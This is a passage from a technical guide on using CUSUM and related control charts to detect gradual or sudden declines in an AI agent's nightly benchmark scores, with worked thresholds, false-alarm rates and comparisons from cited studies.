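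Binomial probabilities still assume that every task is an independent draw with the same chance of success. A team that doubts this can simulate the chart from its own past scores:

1. Collect the session scores from a period in which the team is confident that the agent did not change.
2. Draw scores from this collection at random, putting each one back after drawing it, and feed them to the chart until it raises an alarm. Record the run length.
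3. Repeat this thousands of times and average the run lengths.
4. Raise h if the average is below the desired ARL0, lower it if the average is above, and simulate again.

Chen and colleagues set thresholds this way for a chart that tracks several measurements at once, using 10,000 simulated runs for each threshold. So many runs are necessary because the standard deviation of run lengths is about as large as their average. An estimate of the average from 100 runs is typically off by 10%, and one from 10,000 runs by 1%.

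Resampling can't produce a score below the lowest one recorded, however many simulations are run. If the lowest of 60 recorded scores is 0.70, a real night will eventually fall below that but a simulated one never will, so the simulated ARL0 is likely to be too long. SigmaXL's calculator avoids this by drawing from a smooth curve that matches the skewness and kurtosis of the data, although 60 scores give only rough estimates of both. Resampling scores one at a time also removes any tendency of bad nights to follow one another. Some alarm rules assume nothing about the shape of the distribution, but they usually need more data.

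### The spread of run lengths around the average

A chart with an ARL0 of 938 nights can still give a false alarm long before two and a half years have passed. While the agent is unchanged, the total is near zero most of the time, so the chance of a false alarm on the next night is almost the same however long the chart has been running. Run lengths therefore follow a nearly geometric distribution, like the number of rolls of a die before the first six. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, a chart with k = 0.5 and an average run length of 198 had a standard deviation of 196, and in a geometric distribution with a mean that large, the standard deviation is also nearly equal to the mean.

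The chance of at least one false alarm within a year of nightly tests is then

1 − (1 − 1/938)^365 ≈ 0.32.

About one unchanged agent in three would trigger a false alarm in the first year. Half would trigger one within 650 nights, and one in twenty within 48. So neither an alarm in the second month nor a first year without one proves whether the threshold was calculated correctly.

A team may find it more natural to limit the probability of a false alarm over a given period than to set the average run length between false alarms (ARL0). To keep that probability to 10% over a year, it needs an ARL0 of 365 / −ln(0.9), or about 3,460 nightly sessions. With k = 0.5, this requires h ≈ 6.3, which adds fewer than three nights to the average time to detect a one-sigma decline.

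A limit on false alarms has to cover a stated period, because a chart that runs indefinitely will eventually raise one. In SAS, the user can specify the probabilities of a false signal and of missing a shift, as in an ordinary significance test, and the software derives h and k. SAS warns that the actual error rates may differ from those specified, because the chart has no outcome that corresponds to accepting that nothing has changed. It recommends checking the average run lengths as well.

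### Several charts at once

Teams usually plot more than one number. Besides the overall score, they may track cost per task, number of tool calls, time to completion and separate pass rates for categories such as coding and search. The false-alarm rates of independent charts add up, just as they do when a chart for declines is combined with a chart for rises. Ten independent charts, each with an ARL0 of 938 nights, produce their first false alarm after about 94 nights on average. The chance of a year without a false alarm is about 2%.

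Running more charts produces more false alarms. With the same settings, one nightly chart for each of the 189 endpoints in the study by Chauvin and colleagues would produce a false alarm every five days.

Raising the threshold on every chart fixes this. To get back to one false alarm per 938 nights across ten charts, each chart needs an ARL0 of about 9,380, which means raising h from 5 to 7.3. Because ARL0 grows exponentially with h, this tenfold increase in ARL0 delays detection of a one-sigma decline by less than five nights on average.

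The charts for one agent are seldom independent, since a night when the agent gets stuck in loops will worsen its pass rate, cost and speed together. In the extreme case, ten identical charts would raise false alarms on the same nights, and the first would take 938 nights on average. For real sets of metrics, the average wait is usually between 94 and 938 nights, so the higher threshold is conservative. A team could also keep h = 5 for its most important score and use higher thresholds for the rest.

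### An experiment with three thresholds

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested the effect of the threshold choice in *KAISEN*, a set of procedures for checking whether medical risk models make more errors for some groups of patients than for others. One of the procedures is a CUSUM chart that tracks the gap in error rates between patients who are uninsured or on Medicaid (American public insurance for people with low incomes) and patients with commercial insurance. Each point on the chart summarises 1,200 simulated patients.

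Roy and colleagues did 48 runs, three for each of 16 diseases, with 40 points per run. They estimated the normal level and sigma from the first eight points and kept the model unchanged for the next 12. From point 21 on, they made the model progressively worse at recognising illness in the disadvantaged group. They repeated the analysis with the threshold at 4, 6 and 8 times the estimated sigma.

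| Threshold | Changes detected | Average lag (points) | Median lag (points) | False alarms | Runs with a false alarm | ARL0 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 sigma | 41 of 48 | 1.46 | 0 | 59 | 11 | 10 |
| 6 sigma | 40 of 48 | 2.50 | 1 | 27 | 5 | 21 |
| 8 sigma | 38 of 48 | 2.87 | 2 | 11 | 3 | 52 |

Doubling the threshold from 4 to 8 sigma cut false alarms by more than four fifths and raised the average measured lag by 1.4 points. Roy and colleagues warn that this understates the added lag, because the average covers only runs in which the chart detected the change, and a stricter threshold misses more runs. Every missed run went at least 20 points without an alarm. If each counts as 20, the average lag becomes 4.2 points at 4 sigma, 5.4 at 6 sigma and 6.4 at 8 sigma. Doubling the threshold therefore adds at least 2.2 points of lag, which means a faulty model scores about 2,700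 more patients.

The ARL0 column also needs care, because the false alarms came in clusters. Each value is the number of points without a change (576) divided by the number of false alarms. If run lengths at 6 sigma were geometric with an average of 21, about 44% of runs would have had a false alarm within 12 points. Only 5 of the 48 runs did, and they produced all 27 alarms. All five came from one of the three random populations the researchers generated, while seven of the eight missed changes came from another. In the population with the misses, the gap fluctuated more during the first eight points, so the rule set a higher threshold where the change was hardest to see. Eight points are very few for estimating the normal level and sigma, and errors in these estimates can matter more than the choice between 4 and 8 sigma.

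The thresholds do not carry over to the nightly agent either. The allowance in the experiment was 0.005, about a tenth of sigma, and with k this small, even a threshold of 8 sigma permits frequent false alarms. Siegmund's formula gives an ARL0 of about 170 for k = 0.1 and h = 8, compared with 938 for the nightly chart at h = 5. Roy and colleagues recommend no default threshold and instead advise fixing the tolerable ARL0 in advance, then calibrating the threshold on data from the population where the model will run. This is the procedure described above, but with the team's own records in place of a formula.

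### Weighing false alarms against delay

The right ARL0 depends on how much harm false alarms and late alarms do. SAS calls the formal version of this comparison economic design. This means choosing h, k and the number of measurements per session to minimise the long-run average cost, which usually requires numerical optimisation. With k and the number of tasks already settled, a rough version can be worked out by hand.

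Suppose the agent in the earlier example, which handles 1,000 jobs a day for a company, drops by 5.7 points once a year. Each extra unit of h then delays the alarm by two nights on average, which means about 114 more failed jobs a year. Raising h from 4 to 5 reduces false alarms from 1.08 to 0.39 a year, which is worthwhile if investigating a false alarm costs the company more than about 165 failed jobs would. Raising h to 6 prevents another 0.25 false alarms a year, which is worthwhile only if each costs more than about 460 failed jobs. If the cost of a false alarm is between these two figures, h = 5 is the best whole number.

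The company needs only a rough idea of what a failed job and a wasted investigation cost, because each step covers a nearly threefold range of costs. How often the agent's performance declines matters just as much. If it declined twice a year, both limits would double, and a team whose false alarms each cost as much as 300 failed jobs would do better with h = 4.

The frequency of real declines also determines what share of alarms are false. With an ARL0 of 938 nights, about 28% of alarms are false if the agent has one real decline a year, and about two thirds are false if it has one every five years. People who investigate several false alarms may stop investigating, and the calculation in failed jobs doesn't include this risk. The risk is a reason to set h somewhat higher for a very stable agent.

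The opposite mistake is to keep raising the threshold until the false alarms stop. In a smaller set of six runs, Roy and colleagues' strictest setting produced no false alarms, but it detected four changes with an average lag of 5.25 points, compared with 1.75 at 6 sigma. They caution that a chart with no false alarms may be detecting changes too late, while the faulty model continues to score patients.

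## Why gradual decline shows on the chart before any single session

Any alarm rule reacts faster if its users accept more false alarms, so detection delays can be compared fairly only between rules with the same ARL0. The nightly chart, with k = 0.5 and h = 5, has an ARL0 of about 938 sessions. A rule that uses each score alone has the same ARL0 if its limit is 3.07 sigma below target, because a normally distributed score falls below that limit about once in 938 sessions. For the nightly agent, this limit is about 0.63, or 31 passes, the same count as for Shewhart's 3-sigma limit. Because passes are whole numbers, it is hard to give two rules exactly the same ARL0, so the comparisons below treat scores as normal and independent unless they mention passes.

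### A sudden, lasting fall

Suppose the agent's pass rate drops by one sigma, from 0.80 to 0.743, and stays there. The single-session limit is now 2.07 sigma below the agent's new average. A score falls below it with probability 0.0192, so the average wait is 1/0.0192 ≈ 52 sessions. For the CUSUM chart, Siegmund's formula with Δ = 1 − 0.5 and b = 6.166 gives

(e^(−6.166) + 6.166 − 1) / 0.5 ≈ 10.3 sessions.

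After the average score falls by half a sigma, the single-session limit is 2.57 sigma below the new average. Each session then has a 0.0051 probability of scoring below the limit, so the average wait for a signal is about 197 sessions. A fall of this size equals the CUSUM chart's k, and the chart's average wait is the 38 sessions calculated earlier.

| Fall in sigma | Fall in points | CUSUM, average sessions | Single-session limit, average sessions |
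|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 415 | 672 |
| 0.25 | 1.4 | 142 | 416 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 38 | 197 |
| 1 | 5.7 | 10 | 52 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 17.0 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 22.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The CUSUM figures for falls of two sigma or more come from a Markov chain calculation, because Siegmund's formula underestimates the detection delay for falls that large.

The CUSUM chart detects small falls sooner because shortfalls add up faster than noise does. After n sessions, a fall of d sigma has added n × d sigma to the summed shortfall, while the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only √n sigma, so the ratio of the two is d√n. On average, the chart raises its alarm after ten sessions of a one-sigma fall, when the ratio is 3.2, or after 38 sessions of a half-sigma fall, when it is 3.1. The single-session rule also requires a shortfall of about three times the noise, but in one score,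 and a slightly weakened agent rarely scores that low.

The single-session rule's detection time is also less predictable. It follows a geometric distribution, so after a one-sigma fall, one team in twenty would wait more than 150 nights for a signal.

*Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2024) compared such calculations with simulations of a medical AI model whose performance fell from 0.86 to 0.83. The day-to-day standard deviation was 0.05, so this was a fall of 0.6 sigma. With k = 0.6 and h = 4, the average detection delay over 1,000 simulations was 26.5 days, and the theoretical figure was 25.7. Siegmund's formula gives 26.7 days for the same settings, a day longer than the theoretical figure, because it assumes that the total is zero when the decline begins. In practice, some earlier low scores may already have raised the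 total.

### A decline that grows every night

If the agent's average falls by 0.05 sigma (0.28 points) every night from session 1, after a week the agent fails about one more task a night than before. Leaving out the noise shows how each rule responds to this decline.

For the first ten sessions, the shortfall is no larger than k and the total stays at zero. In session 11 the shortfall exceeds k by 0.05 sigma, in session 12 by 0.10, and so on. After session n, the total in units of sigma is

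0.05 × (1 + 2 + … + (n − 10)) = 0.025 × (n − 10) × (n − 9).

The CUSUM is 4.55 after session 23 and 5.25 after session 24, when it passes the threshold of 5. With scores falling 0.05 sigma per session, a single score doesn't reach the 3.07-sigma limit until session 62. By then the agent's pass rate has dropped to 0.625, compared with 0.732 in session 24.

Noise makes both alarms go off earlier, but it has a much larger effect on the single-session rule. One score below the limit triggers that rule, and such scores become more likely as the average falls. The chance is 2% in session 20, 6% in session 30 and 14% in session 40, so the alarm usually goes off before session 62. Low scores caused by noise also bring the CUSUM alarm forward, and the floor at zero limits how much high scores can offset them. However, the CUSUM total combines many sessions, so one low score makes less difference.

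In the early 1990s, F. F. Gan developed a method for calculating average run lengths on a ramp with noise. The Markov chain described earlier uses the same transition probabilities every night, but on a ramp they change nightly. Gan assumed that the decline stops at some distant session, calculated the average run length from there in the usual way, and then worked backwards one session at a time using each night's probabilities. Repeating this with later stopping points eventually gives a stable answer.

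Sven Knoth wrote R functions for this calculation. The manual page *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift* reproduces Gan's average of 21.4 sessions for a ramp of 0.05 sigma per session, on a chart with k = 0.25 and h = 8. It also lists the CUSUM figures below, which come from *Comparisons of control schemes for monitoring the means of processes* (Zou, Liu and Wang, 2009). The single-session figures come from *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend* (Aerne, Champ and Rigdon, 1991), as listed in Knoth's *Compute ARLs of Shewhart control charts with and without runs rules*. The value of 32 is an interpolation between two of those figures.

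| Fall per session | CUSUM, k = 0.25 | CUSUM, k = 0.5 | CUSUM, k = 0.75 | Single-session limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 sigma | 56.9 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 96.0 |
| 0.05 sigma | 22.6 | 21.6 | 22.7 | about 32 |
| 0.1 sigma | 15.4 | 14.7 | 14.2 | 19.1 |
| 1 sigma | 4.6 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.4 |

The three CUSUM charts have an ARL0 of about 1,730, while the 3.07-sigma single-session limit has an ARL0 of about 930. The comparison therefore favours the single-session rule, but the CUSUM charts are still faster on every ramp except the steepest. With h = 5 instead of 5.62, the chart with k = 0.5 would take slightly less than 21.6 sessions to signal.

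On the 0.05-sigma ramp, noise therefore cuts the single-session delay from 62 nights to about 32 and the CUSUM delay from 24 to about 21. This leaves a gap of around ten nights, rather than the 38 calculated without noise. Those ten nights still matter because the decline is at its worst so far. If the agent handles 1,000 jobs a day, an alarm on night 22 comes after about 700 extra failures, and one on night 32 comes after about 1,500.

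Simple additions to the single-session rule narrow the gap. One version also raises an alarm when four out of five consecutive scores are more than 1.14 sigma from target on the same side. The figures Knoth lists for this version imply that it takes an average of about 25 sessions to raise an alarm on this ramp.

The best k is smaller for slow ramps and larger for steep ones, but on the 0.05-sigma ramp the three charts differ by only about one session. A team that expects gradual decline therefore has little reason to tune k carefully unless the decline is very slow.

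A ramp can also make the estimated starting date too late. Without noise, the total was last zero in session 10, so the usual rule dates the decline to session 11, although it began in session 1. A team investigating an alarm should check for causes some time before the date the chart suggests.

### Two measured comparisons

Yang, Su and colleagues (2026) compared a CUSUM chart with a single-score rule in an appendix to *GeomHerd*, a paper on detecting herd behaviour among simulated financial traders. The appendix used artificial data, which were normally distributed noise whose average began to drift in a straight line at a chosen point. With the settings used, each rule raised false alarms in about 10% of the series without drift. Both rules eventually detected the drift in every series, with a median delay of 28 steps for the CUSUM chart and 49 for the single-score rule.

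Yang and colleagues describe these figures as sanity checks. The appendix does not give the slope of the drift, so its delays cannot be compared directly with the 22 and 32 sessions above, although they show the same pattern. The data were also designed to meet the chart's assumptions, so the test confirms the theory but does not show how the chart would perform on an agent's scores.

Adding up scores helps only if the scores respond to the change. In another test in the same paper, on the simulated market itself, a standard CUSUM chart detected none of the runs with herding, while a single-score rule detected 13%. The single-score rule was hardly useful either, because only 36% of the runs it flagged had herding, compared with 60% of all runs.

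The second comparison used real text from language models. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) measured how quickly a monitor can detect that a model has begun to hallucinate, meaning to write something its source material does not support. The test data contained 2,700 texts, and human annotators had marked unsupported passages in 943 of them. A classifier scored every token on how likely it was to be part of such a passage. One detector raised an alarm when a single token's score passed a limit, and another ran a CUSUM chart on the same scores. Both had thresholds that gave one false alarm per 100 supported tokens.

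Among the hallucinations they caught, the average delay was 17.9 tokens for the single-token rule and 13.4 for the CUSUM chart, a reduction of 4.5 tokens (95% confidence interval: 1.8 to 7.1). When Itkin retrained the detectors with five different random seeds, the average reduction was 3.4 tokens.

These averages leave out the hallucinations that the detectors missed, which were the majority. With a different classifier, a recurrent neural network, accumulation shortened the delay from 13.4 tokens to 11.5 but also lowered the share of hallucinations caught from 30% to 24%, so some of the gain may have come from missing the slower cases. Improving the scores by replacing a simple linear classifier with the better one cut the delay by 12.9 tokens, almost three times as much as accumulation did.

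The gain could be larger for an agent, because an agent's regression lasts until someone fixes it. The unsupported passages averaged only about 11 tokens, so the chart had little time to accumulate evidence before the text returned to normal.

### What the optimality proofs cover

The proofs by Gary Lorden and later researchers concern the worst-case average delay, which is the largest average delay across every session in which the decline could begin and every possible record of earlier scores. For a CUSUM chart, the average delay is largest when the total is zero as the decline begins.

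Lorden's result sets a lower limit on this delay. As ARL0 grows, no rule can bring it much below

ln(ARL0) / I,

where I is the average log-likelihood ratio that one session contributes after the decline. He also proved that the CUSUM chart reaches this bound in the limit. For normal scores and a fall of d sigma, I is d²/2. A one-sigma fall and an ARL0 of 938 give 6.84/0.5 ≈ 13.7 sessions. This is longer than the 10.3 sessions the chart actually takes, because the formula leaves out terms that become negligible only when ARL0 is enormous. It is therefore better for seeing how delay grows than for predicting it.

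In 1986, George Moustakides published the proof that holds even when false alarms are not rare. Like Lorden's, it assumes independent scores and known distributions before and after the change.

A CUSUM chart that assumes the wrong distributions can take longer to detect a change than a method that doesn't accumulate evidence. Itkin also tested a CUSUM chart that assumed the 33 measurements behind each token's score were independent and normal. Its delay was about 41 tokens, compared with 31 for the linear classifier, which did not accumulate anything.

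A ramp breaks the assumptions in a different way, because there is no single distribution after the change. Suppose the average falls by β sigma per session, starting with session s. By session t, the fall has reached m = β(t − s + 1), and that session's log-likelihood ratio is

m × (zₜ − m/2),

where zₜ is the shortfall in units of sigma. For a step, m is constant, so the chart can drop it as a common factor and subtract the same allowance every night. On a ramp, both the weight m and the allowance m/2 grow each session. The twentieth night of the decline should count twenty times as much as the first, whereas the ordinary chart counts them equally.

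The weights also depend on when the decline began, which the team does not know. A single running total can't give the same night different weights for different starting dates. A chart designed for ramps has to keep the past scores and recompute the sum for each possible starting date. If the slope is unknown, the chart must estimate that too.

Zou and colleagues compared a chart designed for ramps with four others, including CUSUM and a similar chart designed for steps. The ramp chart performed best overall when ARL0 was very large. For a nightly test, though, the ordinary CUSUM chart detects a 0.05-sigma ramp in about three weeks.

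### Declines smaller than the reference value

If an agent's average score undergoes a lasting fall of d sigma, and d is less than k, the total still keeps returning to zero, but it tends to drop more slowly than it does for an unchanged agent. The total then reaches the threshold only if the agent has a run of low scores by chance.

The nightly chart takes 142 sessions on average to detect a fall of a quarter of a sigma, or 1.4 points. It takes 415 to detect a tenth of a sigma, and the delay approaches 938 as the fall approaches zero. An alarm after such a small decline is weak evidence that the agent got worse. The single-session rule takes 416 sessions to detect a quarter of a sigma, so dropping the CUSUM chart would not speed up detection.

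*Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) shows how the delay grows as false alarms become rarer. If the total rises on average after the change, the delay grows with the logarithm of ARL0. If the total stays level on average, the delay grows with the square of the logarithm. If the total still falls on average, the delay grows much faster, as a power of ARL0. The proof covers scores with a limited range, but Siegmund's formula gives the same pattern for normally distributed scores, with a power of 1 − d/k in the third case.

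For a fall of a quarter of a sigma and k = 0.5, the delay grows roughly with the square root of ARL0. Raising h from 5 to 7.3 adds fewer than five sessions to the delay after a one-sigma fall, but it raises the delay after a quarter-sigma fall from 142 sessions to more than 500. A higher threshold therefore adds little delay only for declines larger than k.

Zhou and colleagues developed the result for AI agents that store answers and reuse them. Some of these systems keep a counter for each stored answer. The simplest version weights failures and successes equally, adding one for each failure and subtracting one for each success, but never going below zero. If a change in the facts raises an answer's failure rate from 5% to 25%, successes still outnumber failures by three to one, so this counter keeps returning to zero. Adding seven for each failure instead makes the total trend upward after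 the change. With about 160,000 uses between false alarms, this version detects the change after 41 uses, about a sixth as many as the equal-weight counter needs.

The same effect occurs in medical monitoring. When Prathapan and colleagues repeated their simulations of a 0.6-sigma fall with k = 1, the average delay rose from 26.5 days to 184 at h = 4 and from 37 days to 424 at h = 5.

Unlike a small step, a ramp will eventually exceed k if it continues. A ramp of 0.05 sigma per session passes k after ten sessions, and one of 0.01 sigma after fifty. If the decline levels off below k, the chart may miss it for months. A team that cares about such small declines can lower k, or add a second chart with a smaller k and raise both charts' thresholds to keep the combined false-alarm rate the same.

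### Weighted and moving averages

The main alternative to CUSUM is the exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, which S. W. Roberts introduced in 1959. After each session it updates an average,

Eₜ = (1 − λ) × Eₜ₋₁ + λ × xₜ,

and raises an alarm when E drops below a limit. The weight λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.11, the latest score has a weight of 11%, the one before it slightly less, and so on. In the long run, the standard deviation of E is sigma × √(λ/(2 − λ)), or about 0.24 sigma. A limit of 3.03 such standard deviations is 4.2 points below target for the nightly agent, so the alarm comes when the weighted average drops below about 0.758.

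The two methods detect ramps nearly equally fast. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of EWMA control charts under drift* lists an average of 21.1 sessions to signal for this EWMA on the 0.05-sigma ramp, and 21.6 for the CUSUM chart with k = 0.5 and the same ARL0. On the 0.01-sigma ramp, the averages are 58.8 and 61.8. Srivastava and Wu (1993) found EWMA less efficient than CUSUM at detecting a lasting step when false alarms are very rare (*Comparison of EWMA, CUSUM and Shiryayev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting a Shift*).

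The manual page also shows that the detection delay depends little on whether the chart is new when the decline begins. For an EWMA chart with λ = 0.1 and a decline of 0.1 sigma per session, the average delay was 12.99 sessions when the decline began with the chart and 12.78 when it began at session 51.

An EWMA is easier to read than a CUSUM total because it estimates the agent's current pass rate. But good scores can delay an alarm. If a lucky run has lifted the average to 0.82, a decline has to lower it by 6.2 points instead of 4.2 to trigger an alarm. The effect fades as the old scores lose weight, so it is much milder than in a CUSUM without a floor, where good scores can move the total any distance from the alarm limit.

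The rolling average on many dashboards gives equal weight to the last few sessions and none to earlier ones. For an ARL0 (the average number of nights before a false alarm) of around 938, the limit must be roughly 6.2 points below target for a seven-night average and 2.6 points below for a thirty-night average. Without noise, a lasting 5.7-point fall in scores would bring the thirty-night average below its limit on the fourteenth night, but the seven-night average would never reach its limit. After an 11.3-point fall, the seven-night average would drop below its limit on the fourth night and the thirty-night average on the seventh.

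Choosing the window length is much like choosing k, since short windows suit large falls and long ones suit small falls. Without noise, the CUSUM total would pass its threshold on the eleventh night after the smaller fall and on the fourth after the larger one. It does well on both because it covers all the sessions since it was last zero instead of a fixed number, so it can cover weeks of slight decline or a few very bad nights.

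### A second rule for sudden collapse

A single-session limit usually detects a very large fall sooner than the CUSUM chart does. Suppose the nightly agent's pass rate collapses to 0.50 while the CUSUM total is zero. With an allowance of 1.4 tasks and a threshold of about 14, the chart alarms on the first night only if the agent passes 24 tasks or fewer, which has a probability of 44%. A single-session limit of 31 passes would have a 97% chance of detecting the collapse that night.

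In 1982, James Lucas proposed combining the two rules, so that either one can raise an alarm. The single-session limit has to be stricter than usual because it adds false alarms, and a common choice is 3.5 sigma. For the nightly agent, that limit would raise an alarm at 30 passes or fewer. Under a normal curve, an unchanged agent would score that low about once in 4,300 nights, but the exact binomial probability is about once in 1,070. Lowering the limit to 29 passes reduces the false alarm rate to about once in 3,100 nights.

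Using this limit alongside the chart raises the probability of a first-night alarm from 44% to 90% after a collapse to 0.50, and from 6% to 44% after a fall to 0.60. The combined ARL0 drops from 938 to about 720 nights if the two rules' false alarms are independent. In practice the drop is somewhat smaller because some false alarms coincide. Raising h from 5 to about 5.35 restores the original ARL0 and delays the alarm for a one-sigma fall by less than one night.

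The limit helps only a little when an agent is tested every night, because the CUSUM chart alone would almost certainly catch the collapse on the second night. The limit catches it about half a day sooner on average. If the agent runs 1,000 jobs a day and the collapse causes 300 extra failures a day, the limit prevents about 140 failed jobs and adds one false alarm every eight or nine years. For an agent tested weekly, the same half session is more than three days, so the limit prevents nearly 1,000 failed jobs.

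## How many task runs each score needs

The delays in the last section depend on how large a fall is relative to sigma, and a team can shrink sigma by running more tasks. If a session has n independent tasks and the pass rate is 0.80, sigma is √(0.16/n). Sigma is 12.6 points with 10 tasks and 5.7 points with 50. A session needs 0.16/0.03² ≈ 178 tasks for a 3-point fall to equal one sigma.

The table shows the effect on a chart with k = 0.5 and h = 5. K is the smallest decline for which such a chart is useful.

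| Tasks per session | Sigma (points) | K (points) | Average sessions to detect a 3-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.6 | 6.3 | 154 |
| 25 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 68 |
| 50 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 34 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 17 |
| 178 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 519 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 5 |

The run lengths come from Siegmund's formula, which is least reliable for the ten-task session because its score has only eleven possible values. Still, a nightly test of ten tasks would clearly take months to detect a 3-point fall. Halving sigma requires four times as many tasks. The number of tasks needed also depends on the pass rate. At a pass rate of 0.95, about 53 tasks are enough to make a 3-point fall equal one sigma.

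The last row matches a real benchmark. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* describes a company's 519-question test, which takes about three hours to run. Scores on random subsets of the questions differed from the full-test score in the same run by an average of 2.9 points with 100 questions, 1.8 with 200 and 1.2 with 300. The binomial formula, corrected for sampling from a finite set, predicts almost the same errors for an agent that passes about 80% of the questions.

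### Larger sessions or more sessions

A team that can run 350 tasks a week could run 50 every night or all 350 on one night. For a fair comparison, both schedules should give one false alarm per 938 days. The comparison should also count tasks rather than sessions, as Mousavi and Reynolds do in *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, because a weekly session contains seven times as much data as a nightly one.

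Suppose the team sets both charts to detect a 3-point fall. The nightly chart has k = 0.27 and takes 28 sessions on average to raise an alarm, or 1,400 tasks. For the weekly chart, sigma is 2.1 points, so k is 0.7, and a threshold of about 2.3 gives the right false-alarm rate. The weekly chart takes four sessions on average, also 1,400 tasks, so the schedule makes little difference to the number of tasks needed to detect a small fall.

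Frequent sessions detect a large fall sooner. After a fall to 0.50, the nightly chart with k = 0.5 usually raises an alarm by the second night, whereas the next weekly session is three and a half days away on average.

Smaller sessions also reduce the effect of a disturbance that affects a whole session, such as a slow search service. Suppose such disturbances move each session's score up or down with a standard deviation of 2 points. The nightly sigma rises only from 5.7 to 6.0 points, but the weekly sigma rises from 2.1 to 2.9. Adding tasks to a session cannot bring sigma below 2 points, because they all share the disturbance. Unless starting a session is expensive, it is better to spread the tasks over more nights.

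Detecting a decline half as large takes many more tasks under either schedule. With k reset for a 1.5-point fall and the same false-alarm rate, the nightly chart needs about 75 sessions, or 3,800 tasks. The team cannot avoid this increase by rearranging the schedule, but it may be able to reduce the noise in each task's result.

### Fixed test sets and repeated attempts

The binomial formula assumes a new random draw of tasks each night. A team that runs the same 50 tasks every night gets the same mix of easy and hard tasks, so differences between the tasks add nothing to the night-to-night variation.

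Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of variation. If a test has M tasks with N attempts at each, the variance of its average score is

v/M + q/(N × M).

Here v is the variance of the true pass rates across tasks, and q is the run noise, which is the average over tasks of pass rate × (1 − pass rate). The first term measures the uncertainty that comes from which tasks were selected for the test. It applies when the team wants to know how the agent would do on tasks in general or draws new tasks every night. On a fixed test set, only the second term remains.

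Suppose the nightly agent passes 35 of its tasks 95% of the time and the other 15 only 45% of the time. Its average is still 0.80, but q is 0.1075 instead of 0.16, so sigma is √(0.1075/50), or 4.6 points instead of 5.7. An agent that always passes the same 40 tasks and always fails the other 10 has a sigma of zero.

Using the binomial sigma for such a test slows detection unnecessarily. With K and H left at 2.8 and 28.3 points, the chart gives a false alarm about once every 9,500 nights instead of every 938, but it takes 44 nights to detect a 3-point fall. Recalculating K and H from the true sigma restores the intended false-alarm rate and cuts the delay to 23 nights. The binomial formula is useful for planning a test, but the chart should use a sigma measured from the agent's own sessions.

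A fixed set also needs to represent the full test. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* sorted the questions by difficulty, divided them into equal groups and took one question from each. With 200 questions, this fixed subset differed from the full score by 1.4 points on average, compared with 1.8 for random subsets. Choosing each question according to the agent's earlier answers reduced the error to 1.0 points, but the company adopted the fixed subset because it was simpler to operate. The fixed subset also suits a control chart because the agent faces the same tasks in every session. These errors do not include run noise, since the study compared each partial score with the full score from the same run.

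Running each task several times a night also reduces run noise. Four attempts at each of the 50 tasks would halve sigma from 4.6 to 2.3 points, as would running 200 different tasks of similar difficulty once each. However, the 200 attempts are not equivalent to 200 independent tasks, because attempts at the same task share its difficulty.

Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each, and the average score was 0.48. As an estimate of performance on tasks in general, that average had a standard error of 7.3 points. Wrongly treating the 400 attempts as independent tasks gave only 2.5 points. For a chart of a fixed test, the relevant standard error is the one from run noise alone, which was 2.0 points.

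Using more tasks, rather than repeating the same ones, also covers more of the ways an agent can get worse. Suppose an outdated document makes the agent fail one kind of task, which accounts for 2% of its work. A random set of 50 tasks has a 36% chance of containing none of that kind, in which case repeating the set would never reveal the fault. With 200 different tasks, the chance is less than 2%. Adding a task is better than adding an attempt if writing and grading the task costs no more than running the attempt.

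### Charting each pass and failure

A team can update the chart after every task instead of waiting for a session score. This version, the Bernoulli CUSUM, uses the exact probabilities of passing and failing and doesn't need sigma or the normal curve. It comes from the same likelihood-ratio argument that gave k for session scores.

Suppose the team wants to detect a fall in the pass rate from 0.80 to 0.74. The failure rate would rise from 0.20 to 0.26, so a failure is 0.26/0.20 = 1.3 times as likely after the decline as before it. A pass is 0.74/0.80 = 0.925 times as likely. The logarithms of these ratios are the amounts to add:

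- for a pass, ln(0.74/0.80) ≈ −0.078
- for a failure, ln(0.26/0.20) ≈ +0.262

The chart adds these amounts task by task, with the usual floor at zero. One failure offsets about 3.4 passes.

Dividing both amounts by their difference, 0.340, shows how this chart relates to the earlier one. A failure then adds 1 − 0.229 to the total, and a pass subtracts 0.229. The 0.229 is an allowance for ordinary failures, almost midway between 0.20 and 0.26. In a session of 50 tasks, the allowance is 11.5 failures, so 39 passes lower the total and 38 raise it, as on the nightly chart. Mousavi and Reynolds note that the exact choice of the declined rate is not critical in practice.

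While the agent is unchanged, the total falls by an average of 0.0099 per task, ignoring the floor at zero. After the agent declines, it rises by 0.0105. The threshold has to be about 6 to give one false alarm in 938 nights, or 46,900 tasks. The chart then takes about 490 tasks, or just under ten nights, to detect the decline, according to an approximation like Siegmund's. A chart of nightly scores also takes about ten nights once its threshold is high enough to allow for the skewed binomial distribution.

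This near tie is compatible with the findings of Reynolds and Stoumbos, who introduced the chart in 1999. They found that it detected changes substantially faster than either a Shewhart chart or a CUSUM chart of grouped items. *A general approach to modeling CUSUM charts for a proportion* (2000) compares the same two arrangements, with one point plotted per item or one after every n items. In the factories Reynolds and Stoumbos had in mind, items arrive one after another, and grouping them means waiting for each group to fill. An agent's nightly tasks arrive almost together, so updating the chart after each one can save at most part of a night.

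The Bernoulli chart is more useful than a chart of session scores when sessions vary in size. If a crash leaves only 43 of 50 results, the session-score chart needs a different sigma for that session, while the Bernoulli chart makes 43 updates instead of 50.

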